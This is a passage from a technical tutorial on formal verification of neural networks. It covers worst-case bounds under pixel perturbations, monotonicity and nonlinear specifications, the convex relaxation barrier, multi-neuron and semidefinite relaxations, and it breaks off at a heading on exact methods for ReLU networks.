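An adversary may be able to change only a few pixels, as with dirt on a lens. Let S contain every image that differs from x⁰ in at most k pixels, each by at most ε, and let v be the vector of coefficients in the input term. Changing pixel i adds at most ε|v_i|, so the worst choice is the k pixels with the largest |v_i|. The maximum is therefore

v·x⁰ + ε·(sum of the k largest |v_i|).

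With coefficients 0.5, −2, 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, ε = 0.1 and k = 2, the adversary gains 0.1 × (2 + 1.5) = 0.35. Changing all five pixels would gain 0.44. If pixels must also stay within a fixed range, some can't move by the full ε, and the verifier ranks the pixels by the gain that each can actually produce. (The formula in the 2018 appendix limits the number of nonzero pixels, so it applies to the change x − x⁰, not to the image x.)

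The same rule gives pre-activation bounds for the first layer, and using it there can tighten the output bound. For example, if only one input of the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) can move away from 0, by at most 1, then both neurons receive values in [−1, 1]. The upper edges of the triangles then give y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. Ordinary interval arithmetic ignores the limit on the number of changes, so it gives [−2, 2] for both neurons and a bound of 3 on y.

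Although the input step is exact, the dual bound in effect replaces S by its convex hull, just as it does with the graph of each activation function. The hull of all one-pixel changes includes changing two pixels by half as much each. Consider

o = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2),

which equals the smaller of x1 and x2. If only one input may move away from 0, the other stays at 0 and o is at most 0. But the hull contains (0.5, 0.5), where o = 0.5, so no setting of the dual variables can prove o ≤ 0. The ReLU relaxation costs nothing here, and the whole gap comes from the input set. Treating "only x1 changes" and "only x2 changes" as separate cases proves the property, but this quickly becomes impractical. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and there are about 80 million ways to choose three of them.

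### Monotonicity compares two runs

A network is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. A bank might require a credit score to be monotone in income. Dvijotham and colleagues express the property relative to a fixed input x⁰. The set S contains the inputs x ≥ x⁰, up to a limit that keeps the set bounded, and the condition is f(x⁰) − f(x) ≤ 0. Since f(x⁰) is a constant, this condition fits the dual directly. However, each proof covers only one x⁰, and full monotonicity requires a proof for every x⁰.

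To cover all starting points at once, the verifier needs two copies of the network with the same weights. One receives x and the other x′, where x ≤ x′, and the violation is f(x) − f(x′). The input step stays easy because each component can be handled separately. If a component ranges from l to u, its values in x and x′ form a point in the triangle with corners (l, l), (l, u) and (u, u), and the verifier only has to compare those three corners.

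The looseness comes from relaxing the two copies separately, as even a single ReLU on [−1, 1] shows. When x ≤ x′, the true maximum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′) is 0. But at x = x′ = 0, the triangle relaxation allows the first copy to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0. The best hull bound is therefore 0.5, which is too loose to prove that ReLU is monotone.

A remedy is to bound the differences between matching neurons as well as the neurons themselves. If Δ is the difference between the two inputs of a ReLU, the difference between its outputs always lies between 0 and Δ. In the example, Δ ≤ 0, which proves the property. In deeper networks, weights of mixed sign can make Δ positive or negative. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier verifier, RaVeN, bounds the output difference between two lines. For Δ between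 l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u(Δ − l)/(u − l), which is also the upper edge of the ReLU triangle. With l = −1 and u = 1, this line allows a difference of 0.5 at Δ = 0, even though the outputs must be equal there.

Fukuda and colleagues tighten this by splitting on the sign of Δ instead of the sign of a single neuron's input. They tested the method on global robustness, which requires any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε to produce outputs that differ by at most δ. It solved more of the 817 problems than methods that split individual neurons. The method is still incomplete, because knowing the sign of Δ doesn't determine the output difference.

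### Counting a classifier's switches

Some properties combine many verification results. Dvijotham and colleagues trained networks on the histories of 10,000 GitHub repositories to predict, each day, whether a repository will pass 40 commits within 250 days. The input features include the time remaining and the progress towards 40 commits. A useful predictor should not keep changing its answer, so they aimed to bound how many times an adversary could make it switch by altering the features by up to 3% at each time step.

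The method first uses the dual bound to rule out answers for each day. A dynamic program then chooses one of the remaining answers for each day to maximise the number of switches. It goes through the days in order and stores, for each remaining answer, the largest number of switches in any sequence ending with that answer. The program computes these numbers from the previous day's alone, so it never has to list every sequence.

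Suppose both answers are possible on days 1 and 2, but only "no" is possible on days 3, 4 and 5. The sequence with the most switches is no, yes, no, no, no, which has two. If a loose bound fails to rule out "yes" on day 4, the worst sequence becomes no, yes, no, yes, no, which has four, so one failed check can add two switches.

Separate checks can also overcount switches because the dynamic program combines the daily answers as if the adversary could choose a new perturbation for each prediction. If two predictions use the same altered features, the program may count a sequence that no single attack can produce. The result is still a valid upper bound on the number of switches.

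The experiment compared this limit with the best attack found, averaged over 100 repositories that the networks had not seen. The early predictions were easy to attack because the networks had little information at that point.

### Two digits with a shared budget

The other task concerned the sum of two handwritten digits. An adversary divides a perturbation budget ε between the two images, with ε_a + ε_b ≤ ε, and tries to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum.

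Dvijotham and colleagues omit the details of their encoding, but a valid bound is simple to obtain. For each image and each wrong label, the verifier can find the largest radius at which it rules out that label, so an attack that produces the label needs a larger perturbation. It can then discard all pairs of labels whose combined radii reach the budget and take the largest error among the remaining pairs as the bound.

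For example, suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, and the total budget is 0.06. The verifier rules out reading the 3 as an 8 up to radius 0.02 and the 5 as a 6 up to radius 0.03, and rules out every other mistake throughout the budget. The two radii add up to 0.05, so both mistakes might fit within the budget, giving a sum of 14 instead of 8 and an error bound of 6. If more computation raises the first radius to 0.035, the total becomes 0.065, so only one of the mistakes can fit and the bound falls to 5.

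Checking the images separately adds no looseness here, because only the budget links them and the procedure accounts for it exactly. All the looseness comes from the radii. The 2018 experiment used an adversarially trained sigmoid network with two hidden layers. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as tight, but the plotted result covers only one randomly chosen pair of images.

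### Nonlinear conditions

Many useful conditions are not linear in the network's outputs. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) covers conditions F(x, y) ≤ 0, where y = f(x) and F may be nonlinear. The method requires a convex set containing every point (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y), for x in S and y within its proven bounds. Maximising z over this set, subject to a relaxation of the network, gives an upper bound on the violation.

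One of their conditions limits how badly a classifier may confuse categories. Mistaking a cat for a dog is usually less serious than mistaking it for a truck. Qin and colleagues took distances between the CIFAR-10 labels from WordNet, a database of word meanings. A cat is 0.13 from a dog, 0.21 from a frog and 0.28 from a truck. If p_j is the probability that the softmax assigns to label j, and d_j is the distance from j to the true label, the condition is

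Σ_j p_j·d_j ≤ 0.23.

The condition is fairly lenient. If a classifier shown a picture of a cat splits its probability between "cat" and vehicles, it violates the condition only when vehicles get more than 82%.

With y_j for the score of label j, multiplying by the softmax's positive denominator gives an equivalent condition:

Σ_j (d_j − 0.23)·e^(y_j) ≤ 0.

Each term now depends on only one score. Qin and colleagues replace e^(y_j) with any number that lies above the tangents of the exponential curve and below the chord joining its ends. The chord causes the looseness for labels with d_j > 0.23. At zero, where the exponential is 1, the chord's height is 1.54 if the score ranges from −1 to 1, but only 1.005 if it ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. The dual bound could also handle this condition by treating the exponentials as another layer of activation functions.

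Another condition comes from physics. A network predicts the state of a damped pendulum 0.1 seconds ahead, and since friction removes energy, the predicted energy should never exceed the current energy. For a pendulum of mass m and length l at height h, with angular velocity ω, the energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The violation, E(next state) − E(current state), involves both the inputs and the outputs and contains squares.

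Qin and colleagues replace each product of two variables with a new variable and bound it with linear inequalities like those in the section on linear bounds. When the product is a square, ω², the new variable must also lie between the curve ω² and the chord (a + b)ω − ab, where a and b are the limits on ω. For the predicted ω, the chord can exceed the curve by up to (b − a)²/4. A semidefinite constraint links the new variables to one another.

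They also revisited the sum of two digits, this time bounding the expected error under the softmax probabilities, with a limit of 1. This expectation multiplies probabilities from two images.

To measure tightness, Qin and colleagues compared the share of test cases they could verify with the share on which a gradient attack, restarted 20 times, found no counterexample. For the pendulum, which has only three state variables, they replaced the attack with a search over a grid of 239,000 points.

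| Condition | Perturbation radius | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | up to 6/255 | under 0.9 |
| Sum of two digits | up to 2/255 | under 1.5 |
| Sum of two digits | 6/255 | about 13 |
| Pendulum energy | up to 0.02 | 4.0 |
| Pendulum energy | 0.06 | 22.05 |

The appendix gives larger gaps for the digit sum, 4.2 points at radius 2/255 and 19.9 at 6/255, although the network is reportedly the same. With four digits, the gap at 2/255 rises to 26.1 points. Qin and colleagues suspect that the products of probabilities loosen the relaxation. They trained both image networks with a method that makes robustness easier to verify, so the small gap for semantic distance may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

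This method used general-purpose solvers, whereas the 2018 method lowered a dual bound step by step. For semantic distance, a linear programming solver took about 3 to 10 seconds per image on a network with 860,000 parameters. Solving with the semidefinite constraints used for the pendulum was much slower, even though that network had only 120 parameters.

The energy condition also revealed a difference between two pendulum networks that ordinary testing missed. One had a lower one-step prediction error, but the other satisfied the condition on more test cases. Over 200 steps, the more verifiable network's predictions followed the true motion much more closely and eventually came to rest, while the other's kept oscillating.

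### Building the condition into the network

Another way to handle a nonlinear condition is to add layers to the network that compute the violation. The original outputs become intermediate values, and the verifier must show only that the final output stays at or below a fixed threshold. This requires no new theory, provided the verifier can bound the operations in the added layers.

Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition describes the benchmark ml4acopf. Its networks predict solutions to AC optimal power flow, the problem of running generators economically without exceeding the grid's physical limits. The inputs are the electrical loads, and the verifier must cover small changes around a load pattern that has a valid solution.

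Each network in the benchmark has two parts. The first uses only matrix multiplications and ReLUs to predict a solution. The second computes how far that solution breaks each constraint, using squares, sigmoids, sines and cosines. There are four kinds of constraint:

- the power entering and leaving each point of the grid must balance
- the flow through each line must stay within its limits
- each generator's output must stay within its range
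- each voltage must stay within its range

The verifier must prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. The benchmark encodes the constraints in the network because the competition's property language had no trigonometric functions.

The output condition is now linear, but the difficulty is now in the added layers. As with the LiSHT activation, relaxing each operation separately loses the connections between them. For example, sin θ · cos θ never exceeds 0.5 for angles between 0° and 90°, but a verifier that treats the sine and cosine as separate numbers between 0 and 1 can only show that their product is at most the smaller of the two, which is 0.707 at 45°.

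A skip connection can handle conditions that depend on the input. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the output of an aircraft taxiing controller must stay close to a linear function of its input. A skip connection carries the input forward to the last layer, where an added linear layer computes the difference between the output and that function. This adds no looseness to the dual bound, which is exact for linear layers. Interval arithmetic, however, would treat the input and output as if they varied independently.

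### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

VNN-LIB is the standard language for stating neural network verification problems. A query describes a counterexample, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the query. Version 1.0 could refer to only one network with one input and one output, although each could contain many numbers. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between the copies. Merging also means that the verifier analyses a different file from the one users run.

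Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, each with several inputs and outputs. To check monotonicity, a user declares a network and a second one marked "equal-to" the first, requires each input of the first to be at most the matching input of the second, and asks for a case where the first network's output is larger. The mark lets the verifier reuse bounds or track differences between the copies. Another mark, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

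Queries can also constrain hidden layers and multiply variables, so they can express the pendulum's energy condition directly. But the language has only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, so the sines and cosines of ml4acopf still have to be part of the network.

Version 2.0 also makes users declare the type of number in a query. If they choose a floating-point type, the query refers to the network's floating-point behaviour. The type "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may then be unsound for the deployed network.

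Verifiers don't have to support every feature of the standard, and the standard lets them declare which ones they do. In the 2026 competition, every regular-track benchmark had a version in the new format. Four extended-track benchmarks were available only in that format, including one each on monotonicity, isomorphic networks and nonlinear conditions for adaptive cruise control.

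## Why general bounds are loose and what tighter ones cost

Bounds are loose for much the same reasons whether the property concerns an image label, a credit score or a power grid. Some of these reasons result from a verifier's wide scope. Others affect every verifier that relaxes a network one neuron at a time, including those that handle only ReLU.

### Where the slack comes from

In the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the hull bound is 3, although the true maximum is 2. At x = (1, 0), both neurons receive z = 1, and the triangles allow each to output 1.5. Each triangle contains every weighted average of points on the ReLU graph between its endpoints, including (1, 1.5), which is three-quarters (2, 2) and one-quarter (−2, 0).

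However, the first neuron receives 2 only at the input (1, 1) and −2 only at (−1, −1). Mixing those inputs in the same proportions gives (0.5, 0.5). For the second neuron, the same calculation gives (0.5, −0.5). Neither result is the input (1, 0), and the two don't match each other. The triangles don't rule this out because each one relates a neuron's output only to z, not to the inputs that produced z.

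Curved activation functions add another loss. On [−2, 2], the upper edge of the convex hull of tanh is a straight line from z = −2 to about z = 0.77 and then follows the curve. A verifier that uses a single straight line can't follow that bend, and at z = 2 CROWN's line is about 0.4 above the hull. Tuning the slopes recovers this loss in the final bound, so the loss there is part of the optimisation gap. It remains in the pre-activation bounds, which most verifiers compute with untuned lines.

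Loose pre-activation bounds widen every later relaxation. For a ReLU with bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation has its largest error at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). Doubling the bounds from ±1 to ±2 doubles this error from 0.5 to 1. On a short stretch of a smooth curve, the error grows with the square of the interval's width. For tanh around z = 1, a chord misses the curve by about 0.003 over an interval 0.2 wide and by about 0.013 over one 0.4 wide.

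These errors compound with depth, because a looser relaxation in one layer gives wider bounds in the next. If each layer added 20% to the width of the bounds, they would be about six times as wide as necessary after ten layers. A larger ε also widens every interval, so more ReLUs have inputs that could be either positive or negative, and only those ReLUs introduce relaxation error.

Relaxing each neuron separately and letting bounds widen from layer to layer reduce tightness in ReLU-only methods just as much as in general ones. Wide scope itself loses tightness by bounding curves with straight lines, splitting unfamiliar functions into parts (as with LiSHT), and replacing a discrete input set with its convex hull. It also loses tightness indirectly, because most tighter relaxations depend on algebra that works only for ReLU.

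### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues put the methods that relax neurons separately into a common framework, in which each layer's output may lie anywhere between a convex function below the activation function and a concave function above it. The methods differ in which functions they choose and whether they solve the resulting problem directly, through its dual, or by a quick approximation. CROWN, zonotope methods, Wong and Kolter's backward pass and the 2018 dual all fit this framework. No choice of functions is tighter than the convex hull, and Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

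To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best hull bound exactly for a range of ReLU networks. They solved linear programs for the limits on every hidden neuron and then for the final violation. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is a bound on the share of test images that are misclassified or vulnerable. The exact solver had an hour per problem and often ran out of time, so its upper and lower bounds can differ.

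| Training | ε | Lower limit, exact solver | Upper limit, exact solver | Upper limit, best hull bound | Upper limit, Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

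In the first row, solving every linear program exactly lowers the limit by 8.7 percentage points. The limit is still at least 12.9 points too high, because the exact solver proved that the true figure is at most 13.48%. The gap is much smaller in the last row, where training had made the network easier to verify.

Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius that each method could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded, using ten images from each dataset. The attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. Part of this difference may come from the attacks, since a better attack might succeed at a smaller radius.

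The barrier applies to any method that relaxes one activation layer at a time and uses only an interval for each neuron's input. Tuning the pre-activation bounds, as α-CROWN does, doesn't overcome it, because the experiment already used the tightest intervals the hulls can give. The barrier doesn't apply to methods that relate neurons to one another or bound how fast the output can change, or to verifiers that split the problem into cases. These methods don't necessarily give tighter bounds, though. Salman and colleagues note that a semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the hulls when a layer has only one neuron.

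### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) still relax one neuron at a time but keep all of its inputs. A ReLU neuron computes h = ReLU(z), where z = w·x + b. For x in a box, they exactly describe the convex hull of all points (x, h), whereas the triangle is the convex hull of the points (z, h).

In the small network, this hull gives two upper limits for each neuron:

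- h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and h1 ≤ x2 + 1
- h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2

Adding h1 ≤ x2 + 1 to h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. This proves the claim y ≤ 2.5, which does not follow from the triangles.

For the general formula, let lo_i be the end of input i's range that makes w_i·x_i smallest, and hi_i the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the neuron's pre-activation value when the inputs in I are at lo and all the others are at hi. Choose I and one further input k so that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding k to I makes it negative. Then

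h ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − lo_i) + ℓ(I)·(x_k − lo_k)/(hi_k − lo_k).

Every such choice gives a valid limit. A neuron can have up to 2 of these limits with two inputs, 1,260 with ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ with a hundred.

A verifier can quickly find the limit that a given point violates most, without listing them all. It measures how far each input lies along its range from lo to hi, then adds inputs to I in increasing order until it reaches one that would make ℓ(I) negative, which becomes k. For the first neuron at (1, 0), x2 is halfway along its range and x1 is at the end. Adding x2 lowers ℓ from 2 to 0, and adding x1 would lower it to −2, so I contains only x2, and k is x1. This gives the limit h1 ≤ x2 + 1, which rules out h1 = 1.5.

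Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this result. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly, a bound propagation method that chooses its lines as CROWN does. After one backward pass, FastC2V reconstructs the point at which the relaxation has its maximum, replaces each neuron's upper line with the limit that this point violates most, and computes the bound again. OptC2V solves the linear program with triangles, then adds violated limits as constraints and solves it again, for three rounds.

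The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, with average seconds per image in brackets. The names 6×100 and 9×200 give the number of layers and the neurons in each. The MNIST convolutional network had six layers and was specially trained to be verifiable.

| Method | MNIST 6×100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST 9×200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST convolutional, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 convolutional, ε = 2/255 |
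|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7) | 259 (5.6) | 652 (7.4) | 359 (2.8) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7) | 392 (57) | 691 (16) | 390 (15) |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 (51) | 307 (2,825) | 743 (25) | 373 (38) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137) | 528 (3,451) | 771 (102) | 398 (105) |
| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the linear program on six of the seven networks and took less time on all seven. Using one well-chosen line per neuron was usually more effective than solving the triangle relaxation exactly. But on the networks with ordinary training, a large gap remains between the number of images verified and the number on which the attack failed. On 6×100, OptC2V verified about half of the images on which the attack had failed.

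The formula gives a tighter bound but holds only for ReLU, not for sigmoid, tanh or GELU. It uses only a range for each input.

### Active Set and Saddle Point

The joint relaxation doesn't fit the earlier dual methods well, because it has exponentially many constraints and each needs its own dual variable. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) gives two solvers that avoid handling all the constraints at once. Both are anytime, since every non-negative setting of the dual variables gives a valid bound.

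Active Set starts with the dual variables for the triangle relaxation and improves them with a subgradient method. After a fixed number of steps, it computes the point that maximizes the current relaxed objective, adds dual variables for the joint constraints that this point violates most, and continues. Leaving a variable out is equivalent to setting it to zero, so the bound is valid throughout.

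The small network needs only two extra variables, one for h1 ≤ x2 + 1 and one for h2 ≤ 1 − x2. With both set to 1, the relaxed objective is

h1 + h2 + (x2 + 1 − h1) + (1 − x2 − h2) = 2,

whatever values the neurons take. The bound is then exact.

Active Set uses more memory and takes longer per step as it adds constraints, so a tight bound on a large network may need more memory than a graphics processor has. Saddle Point's memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons. The dual variables affect the bound only through a few sums, and the solver stores those sums instead of the individual variables. Each step moves part of the way towards a setting of the dual variables in which at most one joint constraint per neuron has a non-zero variable, so the solver computes only one new term for each sum.

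In return, Saddle Point needs a cap on the size of the dual variables. A cap that is too low may exclude their best values, leaving the bound looser than necessary but still valid. De Palma and colleagues choose the caps by a rule of thumb.

They report that both solvers give better bounds than off-the-shelf software in about a tenth of the time. They recommend starting with the triangle relaxation and switching to the tighter one only for problems that need it. The solvers handle ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions that can be built from it.

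De Palma and colleagues found that the original joint relaxation can give a looser bound than the triangles, although it was intended to be tighter, because it uses limits on a neuron's inputs but not on its pre-activation value. Their version includes both.

### Constraints on several neurons

Another way past the barrier is to limit combinations of neurons. In the small network, the two triangles imply only that

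(h1 − z1/2) + (h2 − z2/2) ≤ 2.

A verifier can find the true limit by checking the four combinations of active and inactive neurons. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the left side equals x1 if both are active, x2 if only the first is, −x2 if only the second is, and −x1 if neither is. All four values are at most 1. Replacing the 2 with 1 gives y ≤ x1 + 1, so y is at most 2.

Constraining groups of neurons within a layer takes a lot of computation because a layer contains many groups and each group has many combinations. The verifier kPoly, which uses this approach, took between 40 seconds and 8 minutes per image on the networks that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used. It verified 441 images on the 6×100 network and 506 on the 9×200 network. OptC2V did better on five of the seven networks, so constraining groups and keeping each neuron's inputs seem to be about equally effective.

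*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) reduces computation by constraining only a few neurons. The method scores each neuron by an estimate of how much its relaxation loosens the output, picks the layer with the highest total score, and selects the top two or three neurons in it. It then bounds sums and differences like the one above. To tighten each bound, it splits the selected neurons into cases, bounds each case, and keeps the loosest result, which is valid for all of them. Two neurons give 4 combinations of signs and three give 20, so the method stops at three. It then solves linear programs with the new constraints to tighten the bounds on the rest of the network.

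Shmuel and Katz added this to Marabou, the complete verifier, and used it once per problem, before Marabou began splitting. They compared it with DeepPoly's bounds and with a version that constrains nearly all neurons. The table shows how many problems Marabou solved, by proof or counterexample, with a limit of 235 minutes per problem. All the networks were fully connected MNIST classifiers. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

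| Activation functions | Problems | DeepPoly | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

The partial method solved 301 of the 344 problems, compared with 202 for DeepPoly and 94 for the version that constrains nearly all neurons. The partial method was slower on many easy problems, where the extra constraints weren't needed. On the network with products and softmax, constraining nearly all neurons solved every problem but took 6,485 seconds on average, while the partial method averaged 54 seconds on the problems it solved.

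This method keeps more scope than the other ways past the barrier because it can start from any linear bounds and split any activation function into intervals. But the evidence comes from small networks, and the results are for a complete verifier with better starting bounds, so they don't show how tight the bounds would be on their own.

### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite relaxations keep track of products between neurons. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out the usual construction. The equation h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions:

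h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

An input x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with an independent matrix entry. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, so the square of any linear combination of the variables, computed from these entries, is still non-negative.

A short calculation gives the resulting bound for the small network. Let t = h1 − h2. Adding the two equations h(h − z) = 0 and rearranging gives

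(y − x1)² + (t − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

So y − x1 is at most √2, and y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.414. This is the best bound the semidefinite relaxation can give here. It is looser than the joint-input bound of 2 but tight enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

The matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so its size grows with the square of the number of neurons. Each step of a standard interior-point solver takes time proportional to the cube of that number.

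A dual version can give a valid bound whenever it is stopped. Each setting of the dual variables gives a number b and a matrix M such that every run of the network satisfies "violation ≤ b − v·Mv", where v lists the number 1 and all the neuron values. If M is positive semidefinite, b is a valid bound. If M's smallest eigenvalue is −η, then v·Mv is at least −η‖v‖², so b plus η times an upper limit on ‖v‖² is a valid bound. A first-order method can therefore improve the dual variables step by step without solving a full semidefinite program.

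Dathathri and colleagues introduced a first-order anytime solver for semidefinite bounds in 2020. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that semidefinite verification still takes too much computation above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration. Most of this work concerns ReLU, although the paper cites one extension to general activation functions.

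### The doubly non-negative relaxation

The semidefinite relaxation of the small network still allows the product (h1 − z1)(h2 − z2) to be negative, although neither factor can be. At the optimum, the matrix entry for this product is about −0.207. Requiring products of non-negative quantities to be non-negative rules this out and brings the bound below 2.414. The result is called a doubly non-negative relaxation because the matrix is both positive semidefinite and free of negative entries.

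*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) makes this relaxation faster to solve by writing the n-by-n matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This reduces the unknowns from about n² to 2n and ensures that the matrix is positive semidefinite. On 100 ReLU networks, the results matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the ordinary semidefinite relaxation left large gaps. Running time grew roughly linearly with network size, whereas an interior-point solver's grew cubically.

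The new problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local maximum whose value may be too low to be a valid bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a separate certificate of global optimality, which is a set of multipliers whose matrix is positive semidefinite. Many sets of multipliers can fit the same solution, and the one the solver returns may fail this test even when the solution is globally optimal. Their procedure therefore searches the valid sets for the one whose matrix has the largest minimum eigenvalue.

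This method works only for feed-forward ReLU networks, because it depends on the equation h(h − z) = 0. It also lacks the anytime property, because an unfinished run gives no valid bound.

### A semidefinite idea inside bound propagation

Semidefinite methods are especially advantageous when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited. Such perturbations form a ball, but bound propagation chooses its lines on a box that contains the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

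The sum of 100 ReLUs whose inputs z_1, …, z_100 form a vector of length at most 1 has a true maximum of 10, reached when every input is 0.1. Each input on its own can range from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(z_i) ≤ z_i/2 + 1/2. The inputs sum to at most 10, so adding these bounds gives at most 5 + 50 = 55.

The bound is loose because the constant 1/2 in each line allows for all the inputs being far from zero at once, which can't happen. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, a single limit on Σ|z_i|/2 can replace the constants. That sum is at most 5 inside the ball, so the bound falls to 5 + 5 = 10, which is exact.

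Chiu and colleagues generalise this by keeping the slopes from bound propagation and replacing the constants with a formula that they derive from a semidefinite relaxation. The formula adds one adjustable number λ per layer, and every positive λ gives a valid bound. In the example, the new constant is

½(λ + 25/λ).

With λ = 1, the bound is 13, far below 50. The best choice, λ = 5, gives 5. A verifier can tune λ together with the slopes, so the method is still anytime. Chiu and colleagues prove that the method can tighten a bound by a factor of up to √n.

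On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, the method verified 63.5% of the images in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN verified 2.5%. Two verifiers that add case splitting or cutting planes to bound propagation reached 5% and 6%, taking up to 289 seconds per image. A very simple method reached 47.5% in almost no time by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a perturbation. Bound propagation was therefore unusually weak on this problem, and the comparison is little evidence of how the methods compare when the perturbation limits each pixel separately. In that case, the box is the true input set, so there is no ball for the new formula to use.

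### Two exceptions for smooth networks

In a few special cases, we can know in advance that a verifier's answer will be exact or nearly exact. Dvijotham and colleagues prove two guarantees of this kind for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, where the perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε. The violation is then a constant plus the smooth function F(x) = Σ_i c_i·h(W_i·x + b_i).

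Their third theorem concerns small ε. Let ν be the length of F's gradient at the original input x⁰, and let L be a number such that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. If ε < ν/(2L), the gradient can't turn very far within the ball, and a simple iteration finds the global maximum. Each step computes the gradient at the current point and then moves to the point on the surface of the ball that lies in that direction from x⁰:

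x ← x⁰ + ε·∇F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖.

The distance to the best input shrinks at each step by a factor of at most εL/(ν − εL), which is below 1.

For the small network with tanh and x⁰ = (0.5, 0.5), ν is about 1.534 and L is about 1.540, so the theorem applies for ε below 0.498. At ε = 0.25, every step cuts the remaining distance to about a third or less. Each point is an allowed input, so its violation is only a lower bound on the maximum. To stop early with a valid upper bound, the verifier has to add to that violation the most F could still increase over the remaining distance.

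The fourth theorem covers any ε but allows an error. It replaces F near x⁰ by its second-order Taylor approximation, which is a quadratic function. Maximising a quadratic over a ball is a well-studied problem that a semidefinite program solves exactly, even when the quadratic isn't concave. If the third derivative of h never exceeds η in size, the result differs from the true maximum by at most κε³, where

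κ = (η/6)·Σ_i |c_i|·‖W_i‖³.

Adding κε³ to the quadratic's maximum therefore gives a sound bound. For the small tanh network, η = 2 and κ is about 1.89. The error is at most 0.002 at ε = 0.1 and 0.24 at ε = 0.5.

The published version of this theorem needs two corrections. It omits the absolute value around c_i, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Two neurons with weights of equal length and output coefficients of 1 and −1 would then appear to have no error. The semidefinite program should also limit the trace of its matrix to ε², not ε.

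These theorems are consistent with the hardness results because they restrict both the network and the shape of the input set. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong and exclude most practical cases. ReLU doesn't qualify, because its slope jumps at zero, and neither do deeper networks. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the allowed inputs form a box, which a verifier could enclose in a ball to apply the fourth theorem. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the ball's radius would be 28 times ε, and the error limit would grow by a factor of 28³, or 21,952.

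## Complete verification by splitting the problem

The triangle relaxation can't prove that the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) satisfies y ≤ 2.5, however long it runs. A tighter relaxation can, but it will leave a gap on some other network. A complete verifier instead splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For a ReLU network this eventually gives an answer, because there are finitely many cases and the network is linear in the smallest ones.

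### Exact methods for ReLU networks

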